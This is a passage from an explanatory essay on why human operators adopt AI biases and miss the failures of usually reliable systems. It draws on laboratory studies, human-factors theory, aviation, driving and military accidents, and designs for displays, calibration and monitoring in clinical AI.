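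People also extended the AI's error to samples it had never labelled. The second and third experiments both included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet seen any advice (d = 0.61). The difference was smaller in the second experiment (d = 0.37).

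Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have needed time to start examining the samples carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The equal samples favour the second explanation, because careless people would have had no reason to lean in the AI's direction. In the third experiment, 81% of people said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but this was not enough to prevent the effect. Someone can notice that a system is sometimes wrong without noticing that it is always wrong about samples that are 40% dark.

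People probably differed widely in how often they copied the AI, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, the error rate with AI averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. That spread is consistent with some people copying the AI nearly every time and others almost never doing so. An organisation with a few very compliant staff might have much the same average as one whose staff are all slightly compliant, but it would need to respond differently.

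The researchers describe the influence as long-term, but the second phase followed the first in the same session. The disease was also new to everyone, so participants had only a rule learned a few minutes earlier to weigh against the AI's labels. A pathologist with twenty years of practice may be less easily influenced. On the other hand, the task was easy to do well without the AI. Real cases are often ambiguous, which gives an AI more room to shape what people believe. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a warning reduced the adoption of bias but did not eliminate it.

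### How a small bias grows

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people into a model and back to other people. Their experiments involved 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, yet people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias (d = 0.34).

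The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of new sets as more sad, although again only half were, so it enlarged the human bias from 3 percentage points to 15.

Noise in the answers explains why. Suppose that people call a certain kind of ambiguous set "sad" 53% of the time, and nothing in the faces predicts when they will. A model that answers "sad" in a random 53% of cases matches their answers this often:

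0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 50.2%

A model that always answers "sad" matches the human labels 53% of the time. Training rewards matches, so it pushes the model to turn a slight bias into a fixed rule. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on other labels. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points, but when they were random except for the same bias, it called every set sad. A model should therefore exaggerate human bias most where human judgement is least consistent, which is often where people want help.

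Next, 50 new people did the task with the network's advice. They gave their own answer to each set first, then saw the network's and could change theirs. Before they had the network's advice, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they had it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average (d = 0.84), rising from 50.7% in the first of six rounds to 61.4% in the last. Since they gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, they must have learned from its answers to earlier sets.

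The bias did not grow in the same way when people replaced the network. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They called 54.8% of the sets sad, which was not significantly more than the first group did. People who then saw these answers did not become more biased. They changed their own answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the AI.

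The AI was more influential partly because of its answers and partly because people knew the answers came from an AI. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person were answering "sad" 55.3% of the time by the end, compared with 61.4% for those who knew the source. The figure was 54.6% for participants who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

Another experiment measured how quickly people pick up a bias they did not start with. Participants watched moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage moving right. A biased algorithm overestimated this by 25 points on average. A group of 120 people used it for 30 trials, along with an accurate algorithm and a noisy one. Their own overestimate rose from 0.6 points at the start to 2.7 afterward (d = 0.28). A group of 50 used only the biased algorithm, for longer. The effect on them grew from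 round to round and averaged 5 points (d = 0.72), only about a fifth of the algorithm's bias.

People improved with the accurate algorithm. It influenced them about as much as the biased one did, but they thought it had influenced them more. Asking staff whether a system has affected their judgement is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have adopted its bias.

### From people to training data and back

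Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of people who had used the first. By the last round, those people answered "more sad" 61% of the time, compared with 53% for the people who supplied the original data, so a second network would probably have started with a larger bias. But the experiment cannot show how far the bias would grow over several generations of networks, or whether something would stop it.

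Biased decisions made at work can enter training data quite directly. Beck and colleagues studied pre-annotation, a common arrangement in which an AI suggests labels for text or images, people check them, and the results are used to train other models. Any error the checkers accept is then treated as a correct answer in the next model's training data.

Checking also changes which kinds of error remain. If an AI makes 50 spelling mistakes and 50 mistakes about the reporting rules, and checkers catch them at the rates Beck and colleagues found, about 9 spelling mistakes and 35 rule mistakes survive. The total falls by more than half, but the share of rule mistakes rises from half to about four-fifths. The next model is therefore trained on fewer errors, but they are more systematic. Having several people check each label may not reveal the problem, because people who have seen the same suggestion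 can agree on the same mistake.

Whether the bias people adopt from an AI feeds back into it depends on where its training labels come from. If a hospital trains its model on which patients deteriorated, rather than on which patients the nurses were worried about, it has a check on the nurses' opinions. An employer has a harder problem, because it never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

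An AI can also influence people who do not use it to make decisions. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces, differing in race and sex, was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Some then saw the AI-generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, and the share of their choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. The others saw abstract patterns instead, and their share went from 28% to 27%. The difference between the groups' changes was moderate (d = 0.46).

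This is the most realistic of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, since the system, its bias and the brief glimpses are all typical of what people see online. But participants were asked who was likely to hold a job, so they may have treated the images as information about the world. Guessing someone's job from a face is also very different from deciding whether to hire them. The researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards, and they say more research is needed on how long such biases last.

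### Evidence from real workplaces

Field evidence on hiring is mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite several studies, including one of recruitment at a large company, that disagree on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. Recruiters who notice an AI's bias may therefore do better than the volunteers in Wilson and colleagues' study, but those who handle a few vacancies at a time may never see enough decisions to notice it.

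A case at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto suggests that exposure to an AI can change a professional's unaided practice. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who runs a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, in which a blockage of the urinary tract can obstruct the kidney. Rickard also oversaw an AI model that predicted each case's severity from ultrasound images, and over time she found that she could anticipate its predictions. In three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

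The hospital presents this as a benefit, and the research team calls the effect "induced belief revision". Vicente and Matute found the same process in the laboratory, but here the model seems to have taught Rickard something useful. The case is more realistic than the experiments because it involves an expert, real patients and three years of exposure, but it concerns one person and has no comparison group. The hospital attributes the change to the model, but three more years of experience with up to 100 children a month could also have made Rickard more confident about which ones did not need a scan.

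The model was in a silent trial at the time, running without informing patients' care. Hospitals can use such trials to compare decisions made with and without AI. But if the clinicians deciding without AI have been watching the model's output, they may already have learned to decide as it does, for better or worse, and the comparison will understate its influence. The SickKids team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care.

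## Why do operators miss the failures of a system that is usually right?

After three years with the SickKids model, Mandy Rickard could anticipate its predictions. Familiarity like this comes from a long run of good performance and leaves a person with less reason to check the next prediction. Human factors researchers have argued for decades that people are worst prepared for failure when a system rarely fails. Two especially influential versions of this argument are Mica Endsley's automation conundrum, which is mainly about reliability and awareness, and Christopher Wickens's lumberjack effect, which is about how much of the job the automation does.

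### The automation conundrum

As a system takes on more work and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over when they need to, a conundrum Endsley described in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017).

People reasonably give less attention to something that works. If checking one output takes 30 seconds and one output in 100 is wrong, an operator spends 50 minutes checking for each error found. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes more than eight hours. An operator with other work will check less, and an employer who bought the system to save time probably expects that. Researchers call this complacency, but it need not involve laziness.

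Less attention in turn lowers situation awareness. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley also attributes lost awareness to poor displays and to the loss of engagement that comes from watching a task instead of doing it. An operator can therefore look at the right screen and still take in less than if they were doing the work.

Finally, operators with low awareness recover late, because they have to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is before they can choose a response. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who needs four seconds to understand why the car is drifting will cover 120 metres in that time. The response may also be poor, because operators lose skills they no longer practise. The National Academies committee describes some oversight as "on-the-loop", meaning that nobody expects the person to step in before an error occurs, and they can only switch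 the system off or change its behaviour afterwards.

The last step depends on how closely performance follows awareness. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined a meta-analysis by Endsley that put the average correlation between the two at about 0.46. Endsley had averaged only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. Using all 241 results from 38 of the same papers, Bakdash and colleagues got 0.29. The share of the variation in performance associated with awareness, which is the square of the correlation, therefore falls from about 21% to 8%.

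*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate link. The true link may be stronger, because awareness is hard to measure and imprecise measurement lowers such correlations. Even so, awareness won't always predict how well an operator recovers.

### The lumberjack effect

In the lumberjack effect, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation depends on which parts of the task the automation covers and how much of each part it does.

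A NASA presentation uses the example of a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. The aid could show all nearby aircraft or only the greatest threat. It could also suggest several actions, such as "climb or turn left", or just tell the pilot to climb. A pilot who sees all the traffic might notice that the aid has picked out the wrong aircraft, while one who hears only "climb" would need another source of information about the traffic to notice the error.

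The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Operators with more automation performed better on routine work and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse after a failure. This trade-off was strongest when the automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing what to do.

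Better situation awareness does not always come with better recovery from a failure, though. In the 1999 experiment *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered less well if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them, but their situation awareness was higher when the automation made the decisions.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness rose and their performance during failures did not get measurably worse.

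Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, which guided crews through procedures, never did. The awareness measure asked crews how important various readings were, and a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Only eight crews took part, and nobody measured their routine performance. The crews' ratings of how out of the loop they felt also fitted the lumberjack effect.

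Most of these objections are persuasive, but the one about the valve can also count in the study's favor. Nuclear operators need to catch bad valves as well as bad software, and in this study more automation did not noticeably stop them from catching bad valves. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they leave open whether the effect is relevant there.

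### Endsley's five ironies

Operators who cannot watch everything may still do well if they pay more attention when they expect trouble, as people do with ordinary unreliable machines. Endsley's five ironies help explain why this is harder with AI.

Endsley wanted to keep people in charge of AI because of the first irony, that AI is not very intelligent. In 2023, Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information in its database and predict likely next words. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley said that AI only recognises statistical patterns. The National Academies committee wrote in 2022 that machine learning generally performed only simple parts of tasks, such as sorting images.

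None of this describes the leading models of late 2026, which can work out unfamiliar games and solve open problems in mathematics. Endsley also said that real intelligence would require an AI to recognise the limits of its ability. Results on this are still mixed, because some leading models often guess when they do not know the answer. The other four ironies get worse as AI becomes more capable or fluent, so recent progress makes them more important.

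The second irony is that people understand an AI less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive, because an accurate mental model of it is harder to form and keep up to date. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form very inaccurate models of AI systems and are slow to correct them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that drivers sometimes get new assistance features in their cars through a software update, with written notes but no test. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system tended to carry their trust over to other, possibly less capable systems.

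The fourth irony is that the more intelligent an AI is, the harder its limits and biases are to see. Endsley told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some biases are obvious, such as when an image generator often produces a man when asked for a doctor. In a less obvious example from *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, people may assume that "similar" content recommended by a website is trustworthy because they don't know how the system chose it.

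The fifth irony concerns fluent language. People normally judge information by its source, its age, and whether it conflicts with other evidence. Endsley argues that a chatbot's smooth, confident answer removes these cues, and that accurate and inaccurate parts can look the same. In a January 2023 test, ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That result is weak evidence about current models, and many chatbots now link to sources, which restores some of the cues for people who follow the links.

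### Do people know when they have lost track?

The third irony is that a more capable AI weakens the habits people use to make up for its shortcomings. People tend to act cautiously and look for more information when their awareness of a situation is poor, but only if they notice that their awareness is poor.

Operators often don't know how aware they are of what a system is doing. Researchers can test this by pausing a simulation, asking questions such as whether a valve is open, and comparing the answers with how aware the operators thought they were. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between the two. This is a different analysis from the one Bakdash and colleagues criticised.

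One reason is that people do not know what they have failed to see. Another is that poor awareness often has no consequences. A driver who looks away for several seconds will usually be fine, and a more reliable car gives them more evidence that looking away is safe.

Endsley illustrates the problem with a study of Tesla drivers. Forty-six percent believed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency, 21% over-reliance, and 15% mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley sees a direct conflict between the drivers' belief in better awareness and the problems they described.

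The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The two largest percentages add up to 91%, so perhaps no driver gave both answers. Both answers could also be true of the same driver. Endsley suggests that Autopilot makes awareness more variable, because it gives drivers more time to look around but also lets their minds wander.

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed an unrepresentative sample of 103 people for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. They recruited mainly through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the participants were men. They counted how many participants mentioned each theme, so someone who never brought up complacency may still have been complacent.

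The study's comparison of two Tesla systems is more informative. Drivers using the more mature Autopilot became complacent over time. Some attached weights to the steering wheel so they could drive hands-free, and some slept. Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished system that also worked on city streets, needed constant supervision and made drivers more stressed. This fits the conundrum, because drivers watched the less reliable system more closely. However, Tesla's warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" may also explain their closer attention, as may city streets, which demand more attention than motorways. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed.

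### Can total harm still fall?

A more reliable system can make people worse at catching its failures and still be safer, because there are fewer failures to catch. Here are two versions of a system, with invented figures:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the operator catches | 70% | 20% |
| Failures that get through | 300 | 80 |

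Each failure of the newer system is more than twice as likely to get through, but the total falls by almost three-quarters. More generally:

harm = cases × failure rate × share missed × harm per missed failure

If the number of cases and the harm per missed failure stay the same, the newer system is safer as long as it fails less than 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, as often as the older one. Here it fails a tenth as often. Even an operator who caught nothing would let only 100 failures through. (Whether either system is better than none is a separate matter, which depends on the break-even calculation given earlier.)

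Kahn and colleagues say that automation has made commercial flying safer overall, although automation bias remains a risk. Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. These accidents show that the problem is real, but the count leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

The argument is weaker when operators were already catching nearly everything. If they caught 95% of the older system's failures, only 50 got through, so the newer system, with 80 missed failures, is worse. The argument also fails if each missed failure does much more damage than before. At four times the damage, 80 missed failures do as much harm as 320 of the old ones. Each missed failure could do more damage if operators recover later or if the failures that remain are unusually dangerous.

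A change in conditions can also reverse the result. If the newer system starts failing on 500 cases per 100,000 and the operator still catches only a fifth, 400 failures get through. That is more than get through with the older system at its usual failure rate, even though the newer one still fails half as often.

If the newer system is biased, the total can also fall while one group becomes worse off, just as a hospital's overall record can improve while some patients get worse decisions.

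The conundrum matters even when the newer system is safer, because organisations often count the operator as a safeguard. An engineer who assumed that operators would keep catching 70% of failures would expect them to miss 30 of the newer system's 100 failures, but they would actually miss 80.

### Accidents on the road and in the air

Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US crash in 2016. McNeill wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and added that this was not a recommended use. In the fatal crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

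The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add controls and alerts through a software update. The regulator began investigating that update the following April. These counts do not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because they do not compare crash rates with and without it on similar roads.

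In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew's actions then stalled the plane, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The crew did not recognise the stall despite a warning, partly because so many other alerts were going off. The autopilot's shutdown was obvious, unlike the hidden failures that worried Bainbridge, but the crew struggled to understand what had happened and to fly the plane in a situation that automation had made rare. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that Airbus's protective automation had eroded pilots' skills.

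The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are weaker evidence for the conundrum. New software activated in error and pushed the aircraft's nose down. According to Kahn and colleagues, Boeing had not communicated the change well to pilots, and a US safety review found that pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Closer attention might not have helped, because the pilots lacked an adequate mental model of the software.

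Lack of time does not explain every case either. Kahn and colleagues also describe the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. The system did not involve AI, but people accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of managers had turned to theft and fraud.

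### Military cases

The US Army's Patriot missile defence system was involved in three friendly fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war. Two involved misidentified coalition aircraft and killed three people. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

Patriot's operators had reasons to trust it. The system had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, and Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of exercising judgement. An official review in 2005 blamed a chain of human and machine failures, so the person who confirmed the target was only one part of the failure. The review also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission.

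The US Navy runs a similar system, Aegis, but trains its crews to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Later analysis found that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of a possible attack, and they reported a descending military aircraft. They relied too little on the system, so training people to doubt a system is not enough to prevent disaster.

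In a more recent disaster, a US strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the 2026 war on Iran. Whether over-reliance on AI contributed is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports US officials' allegations that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

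The allegations involve different failures. If the intelligence was out of date and the operators had nothing that contradicted it, paying closer attention to the screen might not have saved the school. If they dismissed warnings because the system pointed to a target, that would be automation bias.

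## What must a display show for a failure to be visible in time?

If outdated intelligence did contribute to the strike on the school in Minab, a screen could have shown the date of that intelligence. An operator can catch a failure only when something in view conflicts with the AI's output, and the display's designers largely decide what is in view. Human factors research offers two main schemes for choosing what to show, one from a group led by Jessie Chen at the US Army Research Laboratory and the other from Endsley.

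### Actions, reasons and projections

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information a display can show into three levels. Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the system considered. Level 3 is what the system projects will happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the projection is. The levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they don't have to build on one another. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

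A hypothetical warning tool for intensive care might estimate each patient's risk of an emergency in the next eight hours. At level 1, the screen might show that the tool is reading heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, and that it rates a patient as low risk. At level 2, it might show that the rating is based mainly on a normal oxygen level. A nurse who turned up the patient's oxygen supply ten minutes ago would know not to be reassured. At level 3, it might show a 6% chance of an emergency, with a plausible range of 3% to 15%.

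*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display of this kind, built for a simulated robot that carries an infantry squad's supplies. Icons show the robot's location, goal and remaining resources, the main reason for its current action, and its predicted arrival time and use of resources. Auras around some icons mark uncertain information. The display also shows how the robot has classified its human teammates' actions. If the display shows the squad advancing when the soldiers have taken cover, they can see the mistake even though the robot has given no warning.

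Chen and colleagues wanted operators to accept accurate output and override inaccurate output, which is a much harder test for a display than whether people like it. They did not expect transparency to raise trust in general. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, trust in it should fall.

### The task, the AI and the teamwork

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley divides what operators need to be aware of into the task, the AI agent, and the teamwork between person and AI. For the intensive care tool, the task is the patient, so the display should show which readings the tool has, how it interprets them and what it predicts. Awareness of the agent means knowing what mode the tool is in, how well it is performing, and how well it can handle this patient and upcoming ones. Awareness of the teamwork means knowing who is doing what. A nurse might otherwise assume that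 the tool is watching a patient's potassium level when its developers left that to the nurse.

The two schemes overlap a good deal, and Chen's group drew on Endsley's earlier work. For bias and brittleness, the most useful difference is that Endsley separately lists the AI's ability to do the job in the current situation. A system's actions and reasons can look sensible even when it can't do the job well. Chen and colleagues had noticed this problem too. In one of their examples, an operator should know that an unmanned vehicle tends to be unreliable on certain terrain.

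Endsley also wants displays to show the source and reliability of information, along with the AI's confidence. The National Academies committee describes a model by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty enters at four points:

- **Data.** The blood pressure cuff may have slipped.
- **Interpretation.** A fast heart rate may mean pain or bleeding.
- **Projection.** If the patient is bleeding, their blood pressure may fall in ten minutes or in three hours.
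- **Decision.** Extra fluid may help, or it may end up in the lungs, as Adam Hart feared for the dialysis patient in Nevada.

A single confidence figure can easily cover only one of these. Suppose the data are right 95% of the time, the interpretation is right 90% of the time when the data are, and the projection is right 80% of the time when both are. The chance that all three are right is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68%

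A tool that displays "80% confident" may be giving the figure for the projection alone. Showing the sources of uncertainty separately also lets the nurse act on them, by refitting the cuff if the reading is doubtful or examining the patient if the interpretation is. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang and colleagues, describes a project that mapped the uncertainty at each of Chen's levels before designing the interface of an AI assistant for cybersecurity analysts.

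### Three patients wrongly rated low risk

Suppose the intensive care tool wrongly rates three patients as low risk, each for a different reason. For each patient, the table gives an item that would reveal the problem.

| Problem | What the display would need to show |
|---|---|
| Missing data: the patient's last lactate test, which can reveal shock, is out of date | "Lactate: no result for 14 hours. Normal value assumed." |
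| Unfamiliar patient: she is pregnant, which changes normal heart rate and blood pressure | "Pregnant patients in training data: 12 of 40,000." |
| Biased model: it underestimates risk in patients over 80 | "Emergencies among patients rated low risk: 12% of those over 80, 3% of others." |

The missing test is the easiest to show, because checking whether a result has arrived requires no medical knowledge. The number of pregnant patients is available only if the developer recorded who was pregnant and thought it worth counting.

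Bias is the hardest failure to show. The 85-year-old's data may be complete, and the training set may include thousands of similar patients. The only sign of bias is in earlier patients' outcomes, which the hospital has to collect over months and break down by age.

A nurse cannot read all these items for every patient. Chen and colleagues recognised that more information normally means more work, and suggested combining information in simple graphics and having the software do calculations for the operator. The National Academies committee left open whether to show such information continuously, in sequence or on request. One compromise is to show an item only when it is unusual, but then the software has to detect that it is unusual.

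### Calibrated on average, wrong for everyone

The simplest warning sign is low confidence, which is useful only if the figure is right for the case at hand. Imagine a system that states 80% confidence on every case. It is right on 95% of cases from a group that makes up two-thirds of the total, and on 50% of the rest:

⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 50% = 80%

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 15 points too low for the larger group and 30 points too high for the smaller. An auditor who compared only its overall confidence and accuracy would miss both errors.

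This matters to an operator who is right 70% of the time in both groups and follows whichever judgement seems more likely to be right. Going by the display, the operator always follows the AI, and makes 10 errors on the 200 cases from the larger group and 50 on the 100 from the smaller, for a total of 60. If the display showed the AI's true accuracy for each group, the operator would follow the AI on the larger group and their own judgement on the smaller. They would then make 10 + 30 = 40 errors, a third fewer, without any improvement in the AI.

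Developers often correct confidence figures after training. In temperature scaling, they take a model's raw score s for an answer and divide it by a number T before converting it to a probability. With two possible answers, the formula is:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s/T))

A raw score of 3 gives 95% confidence when T is 1 and 82% when T is 2. The developers choose the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on cases they kept out of training. But the same T applies to every case, so it cannot make the system more confident about one group and less confident about another. A conformal procedure instead gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the procedure's basic form, that rate is also an average over all cases, and it depends on new cases resembling the ones the developers used for calibration.

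### Other signs that a system is out of its depth

*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) argues that medical AI often neglects the uncertainty of individual predictions, and reviews ways to estimate it. A common one is to train several models and see whether they agree. Suppose five models estimate a patient's risk of an emergency at 24%, 25%, 26%, 25% and 26%. For another patient, the estimates are 5%, 8%, 40%, 12% and 61%. Both sets average 25.2%, so a display that gave only the average would make the patients look the same. But the models agree that the first patient's risk is about one in four, while their estimates for the second vary so widely that the risk is very uncertain.

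*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) points out that most clinical systems combine two kinds of uncertainty into one score, although they call for different responses. If the outcome is unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty), staff can only manage the risk, perhaps by watching the patient more closely. If the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), they can gather more data, ask an expert or set the model's advice aside. A combined score can lead clinicians to think a patient is medically complicated when the model just hasn't seen enough similar cases.

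Agreement between models is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. Five pneumonia models trained on the same X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH could all learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and would then agree even when they were wrong.

Software can also measure how far a new case lies from the training data. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) proposes showing this distance, as the patient's uncertainty score, beside the smallest, largest and middle range of distances within the training set. A doctor can't interpret a distance of 7.2 on its own, but can see that the patient is unlike the training cases if the largest distance among them was 5. This comparison could flag an unusual combination of readings even when each reading is normal by itself.

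However, distance depends on what the software measures. If nobody entered the pregnancy in the record, the patient may look like any other woman with a fast heart rate. The model may also handle an unusual patient well. Distance doesn't help with the 85-year-old, who closely resembles thousands of patients for whom the model is also wrong.

A system with some estimate of its uncertainty can decline to answer. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (2024) describes a model that combines its predicted probability of remission with its uncertainty to give one of seven outputs, from "definite remission" through "unsure" to "definite no-remission". *CURE-AI* (2026), a proposed design for clinical software, also gives the reason for declining. In its example, the system pauses a treatment recommendation because 12 hours of glucose readings are missing, and asks the clinician to sync the monitor. This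 message suits a busy ward because it identifies a problem that someone can fix in a minute, but the system can only give such messages for gaps its designers anticipated.

### The limits of self-assessment

All these methods fail when the AI has no sign that it is wrong. A display based on the AI's self-assessment then omits the limits the AI fails to detect, which include most of the ones an operator would least expect.

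The National Academies committee uses "self-awareness" to mean an AI's ability to track its own performance and limits, without implying consciousness. In its chapter on situation awareness, the committee asks whether AI can develop enough of this ability to improve handovers to people, and leaves the question open. Endsley similarly calls for AI with a "meta-awareness" of its own limits. Such an ability would help, but it is likely to be weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where operators need it most. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's self-assessment, even when informative on familiar kinds of question, gets worse under distribution shift.

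Suppose a tool misjudges 100 of every 1,000 patients at the hospital that trained it, and gives a low-confidence warning for 60 of them. It also gives the warning needlessly for a tenth of the patients it gets right. The hospital then opens a clinic where the tool is wrong three times as often but gives the warning for only a fifth of its errors.

| Per 1,000 patients | Original hospital | New clinic |
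|---|---|---|
| Errors with a warning | 60 | 60 |
| Needless warnings | 90 | 70 |
| Total warnings | 150 | 130 |
| Errors with no warning | 40 | 240 |

The tool's unmarked ratings are wrong 28% of the time at the clinic, compared with 5% at the hospital. Yet clinic staff would see slightly fewer warnings than hospital staff, and might conclude that the tool was doing well.

The warnings could even do harm. Staff who have learned that the tool marks uncertain ratings have good reason to check the unmarked ones less carefully. This is sensible at the original hospital, where an unmarked rating is much safer to rely on than a marked one, but at the clinic it lets most of the errors through.

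### Independent monitors and raw data

A monitor that does not rely on the model's confidence can catch some of these failures. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule, such as checking whether a sensor is connected or a test result is recent. A more complex kind compares the model's predictions with outcomes. If the tool gives 20 patients over 80 a 10% risk each, about two should have an emergency. If six do, the hospital should investigate, because six or more emergencies would occur only about 1% of the time if the predictions were accurate.

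That check needs no insight from the AI, but it is slow. A ward that sees five such patients a week would take four weeks to reach 20, so the warning would come too late for most of those patients. Good care also distorts the count. If a nurse ignores the rating and prevents an emergency, the tool looks more accurate than it was.

A second AI model could respond immediately, but like a human checker, it is useful only if it doesn't make the same errors as the tool. It probably will make them if both were trained on the same records, even if they come from different vendors.

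Raw data can expose a failure that neither the AI nor a monitor detects. The National Academies committee credits Endsley and Wickens with the idea of showing which aspects of a situation the system takes into account, so that people can better understand its limits or biases. If a trace of the last six hours' heart rate appears beside "low risk", a nurse can see a slow climb even if the software does not treat it as a warning sign.

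But showing the data is not enough. The nursing students in Morey and colleagues' experiment could see the vital signs and lab results, and misleading predictions still led them to make mistakes. It may help to place the data next to the specific claim they could contradict, and to mark what the model leaves out. Raw data also cannot expose a fault that affects both the data and the AI. If a sensor is stuck at a normal reading, the trace will agree with the AI's rating.

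One patient's data also won't reveal a small statistical bias. A nurse could see all of an 85-year-old's readings and still be unable to tell that the correct risk is 12% rather than 3%. A hospital worried about both brittleness and bias therefore needs raw data, which are best at exposing large errors on individual patients, and outcome records, which are best at exposing consistent errors across many patients.

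### What language models can show

A language model can state its confidence in words, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that this statement is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. The paper also argues that a model trained to continue text does not decline to answer by default. That may be true of basic training, but Gemini 4 Argon's 4% guessing rate shows that developers can get a model to decline.

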